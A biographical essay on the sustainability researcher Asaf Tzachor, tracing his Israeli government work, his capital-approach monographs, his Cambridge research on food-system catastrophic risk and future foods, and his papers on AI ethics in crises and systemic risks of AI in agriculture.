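# Asaf Tzachor: his career and his path to research on AI and food-system risk

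## Environmental studies and government work before Cambridge

Asaf Tzachor is an Israeli researcher in sustainability science, the study of how societies and the natural systems they depend on affect each other, with the aim of guiding practical policy. His staff profile, Reichman University's *Dr. Asaf Tzachor*, lists him as Vice Dean of the university's School of Sustainability and as academic director of an honours programme and an energy institute there. He is also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, where he earlier led a project on food security and another on AI in food supply chains. He specialises in water, food and cities, and his Cambridge work brought him into debates on AI risk. He has written about what can go wrong when governments and farmers rush AI into systems that people depend on for food or medical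 care.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers risks of serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A famine across several continents would count even if most people survived. Systemic risk arises from how the parts of a system depend on each other, so that one failure can spread, as when a drought in one exporting country empties shops in another country.

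The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, they believed that threats to the whole human species need far more scientific study than they get. CSER's researchers study environmental dangers as well as AI, so Tzachor's background was relevant to its work.

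### Oxford, London and New York

The earliest degree in Tzachor's profiles is in water. The Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust's *Asaf Tzachor* records an Oxford MSc in Water Science, Policy and Management, dated 2011, which he took at Balliol College on a scholarship from the trust. (Most of his other profiles shorten this to "environmental sciences".)

He went on to a doctorate at University College London (UCL). According to his profile at CRASSH, a Cambridge centre for the humanities and social sciences, he was in the Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy. The department belongs to UCL's engineering faculty. He also worked at UCL as a researcher in a laboratory for urban innovation. An early World Economic Forum profile, *Asaf Tzachor*, lists him as both a doctoral candidate at UCL and a research scholar at Columbia University in New York. It gives his focus as sustainability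 sciences, technology, innovation and "social transitions", a list that does not include food, AI or catastrophe.

### Clean technology and the environment ministry

Tzachor briefly described his career in CSER's 2021 interview *Meet the Researcher*. He started in the private sector, working with people he considers among the brightest in clean technology (equipment and processes that cut pollution or save resources), and then spent several years in government. He names no company or product from his time in the private sector.

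His government years are better documented, though mostly by institutions that later employed him or had earlier funded him. These sources differ on his job title. In English, Reichman University lists him as Head of Strategy and Sustainability at Israel's Ministry of Environmental Protection, while the Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust calls him the ministry's Chief Strategist. The Hebrew version of his Reichman staff profile, *ד"ר אסף צחור וייסקור*, gives a plainer civil-service title, roughly "head of the strategy field".

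According to the Hebrew profile, his largest project there was on environmental justice, the idea that poor and minority communities should not have to live with more pollution and worse services than everyone else. The profile credits him with designing the national strategy, *BaSviva Shava* (roughly "in an equal environment"), and describes it as the ministry's flagship programme from 2014 to 2016. The Jerusalem Post's *Environment Ministry to allocate NIS 183 million to regulating waste* covers the launch of what is evidently the same strategy under the minister Amir Peretz, who had made environmental-social justice a constant theme since taking office in 2013. The ministry aimed to narrow social gaps through environmental action, and it set aside 183 million shekels to overhaul waste collection and disposal in Arab and Bedouin communities. The profile is the only source for Tzachor's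 own part in the programme. It also says the programme improved conditions for hundreds of thousands of residents, but cites no evaluation for that number.

Tzachor told CSER's interviewer that he had overseen environmental science and technology programmes worth $500 million. Reichman University puts the combined budgets of the national initiatives he shaped and led in the billions of shekels. The two figures are roughly compatible, since $500 million was worth a little under two billion shekels in the mid-2010s. But they come from him and his employer, and neither distinguishes money he managed from money the government committed to plans he helped to write.

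He also led the ministry's team on smart and sustainable cities and wrote its strategy book, whose Hebrew title translates as "The City Works". The book reviews trends and problems in urban life, sets out principles, and offers more than 300 instruments, grouped as economic, regulatory or technological. In a statement on the trust's page, Tzachor says he established the first innovation lab in government. His responsibilities at the ministry also included greenhouse-gas emissions and energy efficiency.

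Some of Tzachor's other work was less about the environment than about how a government makes decisions. It included behavioural science, which uses evidence about how people choose when they face a bill, a form or a recycling bin. Reichman University credits him with starting its use in national policy design and notes that he represented the government in Harvard's Behavioral Insights Group and at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies and statistics. The university's profile of him lists no policy that resulted from this work.

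Tzachor also worked on measurement, as chief editor of the government's first statistical volume on quality of life, sustainability and national resilience. This was part of a wider effort to develop such indicators with the OECD, the Prime Minister's Office, the Central Bureau of Statistics and the Bank of Israel. According to the Hebrew profile, the volume led to a revision of the national measurement system and to a committee on sustainable quality of life at the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities. That committee then commissioned two monographs from Tzachor, which came out in 2021. They are the best guide to the capital approach, which he says he brought into Israeli policy.

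### Counting what a country lives on

The capital approach treats a country's wellbeing as something that rests on stocks, which people can build up or run down. Its starting point is an equation from economics, the production function:

Q = f(L, K)

In the equation Q = f(L, K), Q is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines, and f means only that output depends on the other two. Tzachor's *דיונים נבחרים בגישת ההון לקיימות* ("Selected Discussions in the Capital Approach to Sustainability", 2021) extends this equation in four steps, each with its own history.

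The first step adds nature to the equation. In 1902 the economist Alvin Johnson separated natural from artificial instruments of production, which allows land and other natural inputs to have their own term. The second step adds human capital, which treats schooling, skills and health as things a society invests in, much as it invests in a factory. Tzachor follows this idea from Arthur Pigou in 1928 to Gary Becker in 1964. Labour then drops out of the equation, because work is what human capital produces rather than part of the stock. The third step adds social and cultural capital, drawing on Pierre Bourdieu and Robert Putnam, among others. Tzachor admits that this step takes the equation beyond what money can measure. Trust clearly helps a business run, for example, but it is very hard to put a value on it.

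The last step changes the left-hand side. Drawing on Amartya Sen's argument that material income does not guarantee a good life, Tzachor replaces output with quality of life, W:

W = f(Q, K_H, K_S, K_C, K_N, K_E)

The letters after K stand for human, social, cultural, natural and economic capital. All five stocks also go into making Q, so each counts twice, by design. For example, a clean river supplies the bottling plant, and people also swim in it. Tzachor uses the finished equation as a metaphor to make the dependence explicit, and doesn't try to put numbers into it, which nobody could do.

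A country's income can rise while the natural stocks behind it shrink. Tzachor (2021), in *הון טבעי והון טבעי קריטי בישראל* ("Natural Capital and Critical Natural Capital in Israel"), contrasts digging fine sand for construction, which leaves less of it, with using sunlight, which leaves just as much. In an invented example, a country has 100 million tonnes of building sand, digs up 5 million a year, and gets 1 million a year back from its rivers. The stock falls by 4 million tonnes a year, leaving 60 million after ten years and none after twenty-five. National income figures for the first decade would look excellent, because the sand sells and apartment blocks go up. A capital account for the same decade would show more economic capital, in the form of buildings, but also that two-fifths of the sand was gone.

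Whether the country with the apartment blocks has done badly depends on whether anything else can replace the sand. Tzachor regards this question, substitutability, as one of the most important in the theory. Economists who hold to "weak" sustainability believe that technology will find a replacement for any asset, so a country may use up nature as long as it builds enough of something else. Those who hold to "strong" sustainability believe that some assets have no replacement. Tzachor thinks the disagreement is partly about world views and that more data will not settle it. His own position is somewhere in between. He argues that dependence on an asset can end, citing desalination plants as evidence, but he also warns of what he calls a honey trap. When a technology uses an exhaustible resource more efficiently, output rises and the dependence seems to ease for a while, but society locks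 itself further into the process. In the sand example, builders who learned to use half as much would extend the reserve from 25 years to about 67, provided the saving did not lead anyone to build more.

No government can watch every asset, so Tzachor proposes five tests for picking out the critical ones:

- Is the supply limited?
- Does using the asset now leave less for later?
- Is it hard to replace without loss?
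- Does the nation's quality of life depend on it directly and strongly?
- Does the state have the authority to manage it?

Construction sand inside the country's borders meets most of these criteria, with some doubt about the third. Sunlight fails the first two. By his account, no research body or government working on the capital approach had managed to produce such criteria before, and he presents the list as a first attempt that others should extend. He applies the criteria to Israel's natural capital and arrives at six categories: land, soil, minerals and energy sources, air, ecosystems, and water.

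The last two tests limit the exercise to Israel's national interests. They exclude the rainforests of Borneo, the air over China and the cod of the Atlantic because Israel has no immediate interest in them or no power over them. Tzachor makes an exception for worldwide changes that affect the national stocks, such as sea-level rise along Israel's coast. This national focus contrasts with the project on global catastrophic risk that he was leading by 2021.

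Other parts of the monographs are much closer to that work. The capital approach lists stocks but barely covers how they affect one another, so Tzachor wants to supplement it with system dynamics, a way of modelling stocks, flows and the feedback between them. This leads him to resilience, a system's ability to absorb a shock and reorganise itself while keeping its essential functions. He distinguishes between overuse, which wears an asset down slowly and which a government can foresee, and disturbances that arrive without warning and can be ruinous.

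The monographs' title pages already list Tzachor at Cambridge and at the Interdisciplinary Center Herzliya (now Reichman University), so the dates don't quite support reading the monographs as a step from the ministry to Cambridge. They may just as well bring Cambridge ideas back into Israeli policy. What he told his ministry colleagues about capital stocks years earlier may have been much simpler.

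### Fieldwork in fragile states

When CSER's interviewer asked Tzachor in 2021 what had first drawn him to his research, he talked about fieldwork in fragile states and did not mention the ministry. Fragile states are countries whose governments struggle to keep order or provide basic services. He had seen places with civil wars, natural disasters, widespread malnutrition and a catastrophic loss of what he called "natural capital assets".

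He didn't say which places. *Dr Asaf Tzachor*, his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists fieldwork in Japan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, India, Spain, Iceland, Canada, Texas, Jamaica and Mexico. Reichman University's list has Costa Rica instead of Mexico. Few of these are fragile states in the usual sense. Sri Lanka, where a long civil war ended in 2009, and the Philippines, which has insurgencies and typhoons, fit his description best, but that is a guess. Neither list dates the trips, so they could have taken place before, during or after his time in government.

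Tzachor said he was fascinated on these trips by "societies' capacity for self-destructive behaviors", and gave the example of destroying life-supporting ecosystems for short-term profit. This resembles the case of the sand reserve, except that people cannot live without these ecosystems. He made the remark later, while working at CSER, in the year the monographs came out, and he may have seen the pattern more clearly by then than he did in the field.

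## Cambridge: food shortage as a global catastrophic risk

Tzachor told CSER's interviewer in 2021 that his path to the centre had "meandered" through the study and practice of sustainability science. He said he wanted to join for "a more systematic, holistic perspective". Concern about hunger was his main motive for working on existential risk.

None of his profiles gives the date he joined CSER, but it was probably between April and October 2019. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), which covers November 2018 to April 2019, names two new research associates, and he isn't one of them. He was a research associate there by 4 October 2019, the date CSER gives for *Down the Hunger Spiral* (Tzachor, 2019), his guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Weidenfeld-Hoffmann Trust describes his postdoctoral work at Cambridge as being on "extreme environmental risks".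 CSER had a research strand called Extreme Risks and the Global Environment, so the postdoctoral work may have been his first job at the centre, although the trust doesn't say so.

By July 2020 he was leading CSER's project on food security and global catastrophic risks, as well as the one on AI. According to his profile at Cambridge Global Food Systems, a university research centre where he also held a post, the project studied what shocks might threaten the world's food, what would follow, and how to reduce the danger. Its subject was food-system risk, the chance that a shock or a slow decline disrupts how food is grown, traded or distributed.

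### The progress trap

In the interview, Tzachor argued that society is in a "progress trap", in which the methods that fed a growing population now endanger its food supply. In his account, farmers trying to feed more people turned to a few high-yielding crops that need little attention and are easy to harvest. According to *Famine Dynamics* (Tzachor, 2020), a paper for the Turkish think tank Global Relations Forum, wheat, maize, rice and soybeans now take up about half the world's cropland. International trade also led many countries to depend on a few exporters and shipping routes.

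As food production expanded, farmers cleared forests and wore out soils, and fleets emptied fisheries. Food production, from making fertiliser to selling food in shops, came to account for about a third of human greenhouse gas emissions. A warmer climate, poorer soil and emptier seas in turn threaten future harvests and catches. Farmers and fishers have to produce more because the population is still growing, but if they use the same methods, they worsen the damage and, in Tzachor's image, "saw off the branch civilization sits on".

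The term "progress trap" comes from the writer Ronald Wright's *A Short History of Progress* (2004). Tzachor credits Wright in *Famine Dynamics* but then partly withdraws the idea because, he writes, systems science prevents us from believing in progress traps. An apparent trap is a set of feedback loops, which people can find and alter. By the 2021 interview he was using the term again without this qualification.

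### Four pathways to collapse

Tzachor describes four reinforcing loops that could break up the global food system. A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes and effects that strengthens the change that started it. In a balancing loop, the chain weakens that change, as when high prices lead farmers to plant more and prices fall again.

One loop works through the climate. A larger and richer population eats more meat and dairy, which takes more grain and soybeans for feed, and growing those crops adds to warming. Warming increases further as melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, thawing permafrost releases methane, and burning forests release carbon. The added heat then harms crops. This loop is the best supported of the four. Tzachor cites a study which found that, between 1980 and 2008, changing weather cut world wheat production by 5.5 per cent and maize by 3.8 per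 cent compared with what farmers would otherwise have grown. Total harvests of both crops still rose over the period.

Another loop involves fisheries. Of 600 fish stocks that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization monitored, fleets were fishing 58 per cent to the limit and 31 per cent beyond it. A stock at its limit can't support a bigger catch, but it isn't necessarily shrinking. Warmer, more acidic water also strains stocks, as does fertiliser runoff, which depletes oxygen in coastal waters. A collapse would hurt food supplies, because fish provides about 17 per cent of the animal protein people eat, and up to half in some developing countries. Tzachor expects people who lose their living from fishing to migrate. For this to be a loop, their migration would have to damage harvests on land, but he says little about how it would.

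The third pathway is political. When crops fail, prices rise and hungry people riot or leave. The unrest deters investors who might have paid for farms to adapt to the climate, so the next drought does more harm. Some evidence supports the early links. The International Food Policy Research Institute connected the 2007–2008 food crisis with unrest in 61 countries and violent riots in 23. There were other causes, including the financial crisis, and Tzachor calls food insecurity only a contributing factor in the Arab Spring. The link between unrest and lower investment, which makes the pathway a feedback loop, is supported by a single citation and no figures.

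The last threats are pests, livestock diseases and storms, which strike farms and the transport between them. Cyclone Nargis flooded 783,000 hectares of farmland in Myanmar in 2008, and Hurricane Harvey stopped grain exports from Texas Gulf ports in 2017. Bad weather can therefore break a supply chain, but both of these disruptions were regional. Tzachor quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, as finding that climate change has already increased some pest infestations and decreased others.

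He also asks readers to consider all of this happening together, in a "perfect storm" that would push billions of people into malnutrition. This scenario is conjecture, as he more or less acknowledges. The diagrams in the 2019 post are captioned "a dynamic hypothesis", and *Famine Dynamics* states that it is not a work of foresight and calculates no probabilities.

The method also favoured loops of this kind. For *Famine Dynamics*, Tzachor interviewed ten experts with past or present ties to the UN's climate and food bodies or to CGIAR, a global consortium of agricultural research institutes. He asked each for one or two harmful domino effects of modern farming that came back to disrupt yields or supply chains. He then checked the most common answers against more than 130 sources. Experts had no opportunity to say that an effect would fade out, or that trade and new planting would offset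 it. The same four pathways had appeared in the 2019 post, which mentions no interviews.

Catherine Richards, an engineer who became one of Tzachor's regular co-authors, tested the evidence more directly. In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) searched about 3,000 publications for studies that used data from 1990 onwards to connect climate change with food insecurity and its worst effects. They used starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration as stand-ins for societal collapse because the known collapses, such as that of the Classic Maya, happened more than a century ago, mostly in ancient times, and to relatively isolated societies. They presented their findings as a map of causes in which a thicker line means more studies.

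Richards and colleagues knew of no study that had used data to examine how climate change could cause a present-day society to collapse. They also gave a more balanced account of trade than Tzachor did. Trade protects a country whose harvest fails by letting it buy food from others, until exporters close their borders.

### Whether hunger is already a catastrophe

CSER's stated remit is existential risk, and Tzachor includes chronic hunger although it has not ended civilisation. At the end of the 2019 post he asks, "How many lives lost to hunger make a catastrophe?" and wonders whether the threshold is a million deaths or ten million. He answers with the number of people who are undernourished, 821 million, rather than the much smaller number who die of hunger, and concludes that in many respects the catastrophe has already come. In the interview he grouped hunger with climate change and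 the mass extinction of species as the most prevalent and persistent of current global catastrophic risks.

Global catastrophic risk is the broader category, and hunger certainly affects enough people to qualify, but the word "risk" fits it badly. Many researchers in the field reserve the term for rare and very large events, partly because few institutions prepare for things that have never happened. Hunger happens every day, and whole UN agencies work on it. Using the same term for both makes it harder to see which dangers are being neglected.

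Tzachor's claim that hunger, climate change and extinction are "all locked in vicious circles" is a better argument than the headcount. If feeding hungry people in the usual way makes a much larger failure of the food system more likely, anyone studying that failure has to study present hunger too. But the argument holds only if the feedback loops are real and strong, and there is little evidence for complete loops.

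### Catherine Richards

Richards trained in civil and environmental engineering at the University of Newcastle in Australia and worked in the energy and water industries before moving to Cambridge. According to her Use Less Group profile, *Dr Catharine Richards*, she joined the Cambridge research group in 2017 and completed her doctorate, on the link between climate change, food systems and societal collapse, in 2021. CSER says she was at the centre from 2020 to 2022, studying risks to complex infrastructure, including water, energy and food.

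She and Tzachor probably came to write together because she was finishing a thesis on food and collapse at the centre where he led the food project, though neither profile gives the reason. She now works as a management consultant at a firm CSER describes as "top tier" but does not name.

### Foods grown in closed systems

*Famine Dynamics* had called for a complete redesign of food production but gave few details. *Future Foods For Risk-Resilient Diets* (2021), which Tzachor wrote with Richards and Lauren Holt, also of CSER, described one possible part of it. "Future foods" are foods such as algae, insects and fungal protein that people can grow in closed, modular systems. Other researchers had already recommended them as nutritious and sustainable, and the paper's new claim was that they could keep feeding people through a shock.

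The three reviewed around 500 scientific papers, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Kelp, maggots and mycoprotein among future foods that must be mass-farmed*. Inverse's *Algae, house-flies, and 4 other weird foods scientists say are the future* reports that Tzachor and his colleagues also spent two years on fieldwork to assess the most promising systems. They favoured spirulina and chlorella (both microscopic algae), sugar kelp, molluscs, mycoprotein (protein from fungi), and the larvae of flies and mealworm beetles. They left out cell-grown meat, which they judged too new, too energy-intensive and not yet economic.

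Most of these foods grow in containers. Algae grow in a photobioreactor, a set of lit tubes or plates. Fungi ferment in tanks with controlled acidity, and insect larvae live in stacked units and eat organic waste. TABLE, a platform for research and debate on food systems, summarises three ways this should help in a crisis. Walls keep out bad weather and much contamination. If one module fails, the others keep running. A community that grows its own food nearby, in a "polycentric food network" (the paper's term), depends less on distant exporters. On a remote Pacific island where many women lack iron, for example, residents could grow an iron-rich food themselves.

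The paper also discusses the barriers. Some regions don't have enough energy to light and heat the equipment. The systems are expensive, they need skilled staff and constant monitoring, and they use some of the same fertilisers as ordinary farms. Many people don't want to eat maggots, and seafood farms can still be contaminated by plastics and toxins.

In TED's *Insects, fungi and algae* (2021), Tzachor responds to the energy problem by proposing to connect the facilities to renewable power. He says algae units that take their carbon dioxide from the air would then be "carbon negative", though most of the carbon in food returns to the air once people eat it. Renewable power deals with the emissions but doesn't help a town with an unreliable grid, where a power cut would stop the bioreactor as a drought stops crops from growing. The island in the example might well have this problem.

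Tzachor has less to offer on cost. He told TED that the change would need money and support from governments, businesses and private investors. He also argued that local people could run the units and keep the jobs, which is a reason to invest but doesn't make the food cheaper.

He suggests grinding insects and algae into pasta, burgers and energy bars for people who dislike the idea of eating them. This may work less well for microalgae. A later review, *Microalgae biotechnology and its role in sustainable and healthy food design*, reports that their strong green colour, powdery texture and "marine" taste make them hard to use as ingredients. Manufacturers can hide these qualities with more processing, but that raises cost and energy use, which are the other two objections to these foods.

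The food scholar Colin Sage makes a more basic objection in *Challenging high-tech solutionism in an era of polycrisis* (2024). He argues that promoters of novel foods tend to pick out a single problem, such as a protein shortage, and offer a technology for it. Companies may then gain more control over food, and its place in culture and shared meals is overlooked. Sage's main example is precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes make food ingredients, so the criticism only partly fits Tzachor. Tzachor wants small units under local control, and he had rejected "silver bullets" outright in *Famine Dynamics*. But the claim in the Cambridge press release that these foods could eradicate global malnutrition comes close to presenting them as a silver bullet.

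Tzachor made a more modest claim in Popular Science's *Maggots and algae could be the sustainable snacks of the future*, where he said that people would keep eating vegetables, fruits and legumes from ordinary farms and that the new foods would supplement them. If so, future foods could protect people against a shortage of protein, iron or vitamins, but they would do much less to reduce the world's dependence on wheat, maize and rice, where the progress trap begins.

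### Smaller volcanoes, larger losses

Tzachor also studied hidden dependence in volcanic risk, a subject further from food. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), Lara Mani, Tzachor and Paul Cole argue that researchers on global catastrophe have paid too much attention to the largest eruptions. The Volcanic Explosivity Index runs from 0 to 8, and at the upper end each step means roughly ten times as much erupted material. Most work on global volcanic risk deals with levels 7 and 8. Mani, Tzachor and Cole focus on levels 3 to 6, where an eruption could do worldwide harm if it happened near something the world economy relies on.

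Mani and colleagues' main example is Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, a level 4 eruption whose ash closed European airspace in 2010 and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted with a hundred times the force in 1991 but cost about $740 million in 2021 prices, though that figure doesn't account for the hundreds of people it killed. Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points" where volcanoes are close to vital infrastructure. One is the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, which at least 17 submarine cables run through. Another is the Strait of Malacca, which carries about 40 per cent of world trade. A third is northern Taiwan, where ash could cut off the leading maker of advanced computer chips from its port and its electricity.

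These events count as global catastrophes only under a broad definition, as hunger does. The paper counts events that might damage human welfare on a global scale, and a week of cancelled flights is far less severe than the end of civilisation. Its largest loss estimates, $2.51 trillion over five years for Mount Merapi in Indonesia and $7.63 trillion for Mount Rainier in the United States, assume level 6 eruptions, the size of Pinatubo's. The practical advice doesn't depend on the label. Mani and colleagues want governments and researchers to map which systems would fail together and make them less exposed, which is possible with cables and shipping routes but largely impossible with a supervolcano.

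## How he came to study AI: the papers of 2020 and 2022

In June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, Tzachor, Whittlestone and two other Cambridge colleagues published a short comment, *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its starting point was that AI tools might save lives, which was a reason to use them at once, but that haste makes the ethical problems harder to handle.

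CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020) proposed "ethics with urgency", meaning ethical checks on AI that are fast enough to keep up with deployment. This would require at least rapid foresight about what could go wrong, a way to make sure that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight.

A hospital might want software to rank patients by how likely they are to need intensive care. Foresight would mean spending a few days working out how the ranking could fail, perhaps because the software was trained on data from younger patients than the hospital's own. Doctors could check its behaviour by running it on last month's patients, whose outcomes they already know. An outside reviewer would keep examining the results after launch, since both the patients and the virus may change.

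Tzachor and his colleagues suggested that these checks could bring the benefits sooner, because the public would trust the technology more. This is plausible for a contact-tracing app, which is useless if few people install it, but less convincing for the hospital software, which patients don't choose and which the checks would only delay. Jess Whittlestone, the second author, made a better case to a journalist at MIT Technology Review, arguing that AI will be quicker to deploy in a crisis if its makers have built the ethics in beforehand (Heaven, 2020, *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*). That is sound advice for the next emergency, but it would not have helped a hospital that had an untested tool in the spring of 2020.

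Later evidence suggests that less was at stake than Tzachor and his colleagues assumed in their comment. CSER had called the pandemic an unprecedented opportunity to use AI for global benefit. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (2025) cites a study by the French data-protection authority finding that AI played only a subsidiary role. One reason was that AI learns from past cases, and no suitable data existed from earlier pandemics on that scale. The review recommends keeping immature technology out of public health, which is a slower remedy than urgent ethics. Another review from the same year, *The role of artificial intelligence in pandemic responses*, makes much the same case as the comment, so the idea is still current.

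### The co-authors and the funders

When the comment came out, Whittlestone was at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge centre for AI research. Tzachor was the first author, but Heaven presented the comment as the work of Whittlestone "and her colleagues" and interviewed her about it. Whittlestone wanted technical expertise at every level of AI's development and use, and ethics to be an ordinary part of the work. She probably brought much of the comment's thinking on AI ethics, while Tzachor knew from his ministry years how governments make decisions.

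Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been involved with AI risk since at least 2015. That December, his *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced the grant that created CFI, with Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, as one of its two leaders. He had also written for *Nature Machine Intelligence* before, and was among the contributors the journal invited to look back on the year in Rich, Rudin and colleagues (2020), *AI reflections in 2019*. He is the only person besides Tzachor to have worked on both the 2020 comment and the 2022 farming paper, which makes him the likeliest link between a food researcher and the study of AI risk. He was CSER's Executive Director in 2022. Matthew Connelly became the centre's new Director in July 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *University of Cambridge*.

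The comment's remaining author, Lalitha Sundaram, worked on biological risks at CSER, an obvious qualification for writing about a pandemic.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation and three other foundations helped to pay for the comment, and Templeton also funded the farming paper. It had given Cambridge a grant for work on extreme technological risk. The grant holders hope to make it less likely that humanity is "wiped out by its own technological success", according to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. The grant shows that Cambridge had money for research on dangerous technology, though it is unclear whether this grant paid for either paper.

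### Private data, emergency powers and interrupted fieldwork

Tzachor gave some of his reasons in January 2021, when the journal again printed short reflections by its contributors. He was worried about the misuse of private data and about emergency powers that outlast the emergency. Both worries concern what governments and companies might do with technology that works. Another contributor, Jobin (2021), objected in *AI reflections in 2020* to how often people apply AI to problems that algorithms cannot solve. The later finding that AI did little against COVID-19 fits her concern better than his.

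In the same reflections, Tzachor turned from the pandemic to climate disasters, which put governments under similar pressure to act fast and are much closer to his own subject. He also mentioned that fieldwork on the barriers to AI adoption had stopped. His interest in AI may therefore predate the comment. He was leading CSER's project on AI in food supply chains within weeks of the comment, and a research project usually takes longer than that to set up. Plausibly, he was already studying why people do or don't adopt AI when the pandemic gave him an occasion to write about AI's dangers.

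### AI on the farm

Tzachor brought the two subjects together in February 2022, by which time he was also affiliated with Reichman University. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, Tzachor, Devare, King and colleagues (2022) examined what could go wrong as machine learning spreads through farming. (Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data, and an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.) The paper is a "perspective", an article that argues from existing research, and contains no new data.

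Medha Devare and Brian King both worked at the Platform for Big Data in Agriculture run by CGIAR, the research consortium where Tzachor had found people to interview for *Famine Dynamics*. They knew what farm data look like and why so little is usable. Tzachor's other two co-authors were Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, also of CSER. According to the paper, all five contributed equally to the writing, so matching a person to a passage would be guesswork.

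Avin's later work is close to the paper's concern with failures that spread. In 2024 DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that he would lead a grants programme on "systemic safety" at the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) while a researcher at CSER. The programme was to study how AI could harm society as a whole and how institutions and infrastructure can adapt. Computer Weekly reported its budget in *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. AISI's list of awardees includes a project on the safety of AI agents that operate computers and another on AI-made disinformation during security incidents. Avin plausibly brought a similar interest in accidents and attacks to the farming paper.

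The paper's first group of risks comes from data. Research institutes hold large collections, but in incompatible formats. Decades of research have also produced much more data on wheat, rice and maize than on cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter more to the poorest growers. Mixed systems such as silvopasture, in which animals graze among trees, are also poorly recorded. The narrow choice of crops that Tzachor blames for the progress trap therefore also limits what AI can learn. A model with these gaps may give bad advice to smallholders, who farm small plots, often mainly to feed their households. They may then stop trusting digital agricultural extension, the services that bring them farming advice from researchers and governments.

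Other risks come from the goals designers set for a model and from who can use it. Software designed only to maximise yield does not account for damage to soil or rivers. It may also ignore the workers, who include more than 98 million children in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock. The University of Cambridge press release quotes Tzachor as saying that systems that ignore labour could help to sustain exploitation. The paper gives no example, but a program that ranks crops by profit and takes labour costs as given would favour a crop picked by unpaid children.

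Smallholders run about 475 million of the world's 570 million farms, and many lack the internet connection or money to use AI. Larger farms would then pull further ahead. This danger and the danger of bad advice affect different farmers, or the same farmers at different times, because a farmer who does not use AI cannot be harmed by its mistakes.

The last group concerns deployment at scale, where a single fault or attack could reach many farms at once. Tzachor and his co-authors mention ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, and attacks on self-driving tractors and automatic sprayers. They cite two real attacks from 2021, on JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and on NEW Cooperative, an American firm that supplies feed grain for 11 million animals. These attacks show that criminals target the food industry, but both were on company computer systems,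 and neither involved AI running a farm.

### One faulty model and many fields

The paper's example of an accident starts with monocultures, large areas planted with a single variety of one crop. The same set of algorithms waters, fertilises and inspects all of them. A mistake in the model or a badly calibrated sensor causes the algorithms to apply too much fertiliser. The excess damages the microbes that keep the soil productive, and harvests fail across a region.

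An invented example shows why sharing a model matters. Suppose a region has 1,000 equal farms, each with a 1 per cent chance every year of a fertiliser error that destroys half its harvest. If the farms make their decisions separately, about ten make the error in a typical year, and hardly ever more than 25. The region loses around 0.5 per cent of its crop, which trade and stored grain can easily cover. If all 1,000 farms follow one model with the same 1 per cent chance of error, the average loss is still 0.5 per cent a year. But all of that loss comes in the one year in 100 when the model is wrong and the region loses half its crop.

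A shared model might well be more reliable, since its maker can test it more thoroughly and can correct an error for every farmer once one reports it. If this cut the chance of error to 0.1 per cent, the average loss would fall by nine-tenths, but the loss in a bad year would be just as large.

Tzachor and his colleagues also warn of "flash crashes", sudden failures in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. The over-fertilising example fits this warning less well, because damage to soil usually builds up over seasons. Fertiliser also costs money, so a grower has both time and a reason to notice. Noticing may not be enough, though, because a farmer who hopes for a bigger crop might welcome the faulty model's advice. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, report that many farmers already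 misuse precision equipment to put on more nitrogen for this reason.

The paper predicts that commercial growers will depend on a few machine-learning platforms, and names TensorFlow and PyTorch. These are libraries of code that programmers use to build and train models. Two companies can both use PyTorch and still sell products that have learned from different data and recommend different amounts of fertiliser. An error in one product's advice would not appear in the other. The accident in the example would require the farms to share a trained model, a stream of sensor data or a supplier's control system. Using the same library doesn't show that they share any of these.

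A common library does matter for security, because malicious code hidden in it could get into many products. That supports the paper's warning about attacks, but not the fertiliser example. In its summary of the paper, TABLE repeats the point about TensorFlow and PyTorch without making this distinction.

The share of farmland managed on each supplier's instructions would be better evidence. Galaz and colleagues found 1,114 companies developing AI and related technology for farming, forestry and aquaculture, but that number doesn't show how much land each one serves. They also warn that equipment makers are becoming data companies that could lock farmers into bad contracts. That kind of concentration would make the example more realistic.

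### Cooperatives, anthropologists and sandboxes

For the data problems, the paper recommends common standards and data cooperatives, which farmers own and control. Members of one American cooperative, the Ag Data Coalition, store their records in a secure repository and decide which agencies or researchers may see them. Another pools its members' data and gives them analysis of their own farming. The paper notes that farmers deserve payment if a company profits from their data, but that a high price would shut out non-profit projects, so it suggests charging commercial users and others differently. It also refers readers to the tools of CGIAR's data platform, where, as TABLE notes, Devare and King worked.

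To broaden designers' aims, the paper borrows a framework called responsible innovation, in which developers try to foresee harm, question their own assumptions, include the people affected and change course when needed. Examples include bringing rural anthropologists and ecologists into AI laboratories, paying smallholders without internet access to take part in discussions, and creating legal mechanisms for imposing moratoria on high-risk systems. The 2020 comment also emphasized foresight and oversight, but it proposed checks that were not supposed to slow anything down, whereas moratoria are intended to cause delay.

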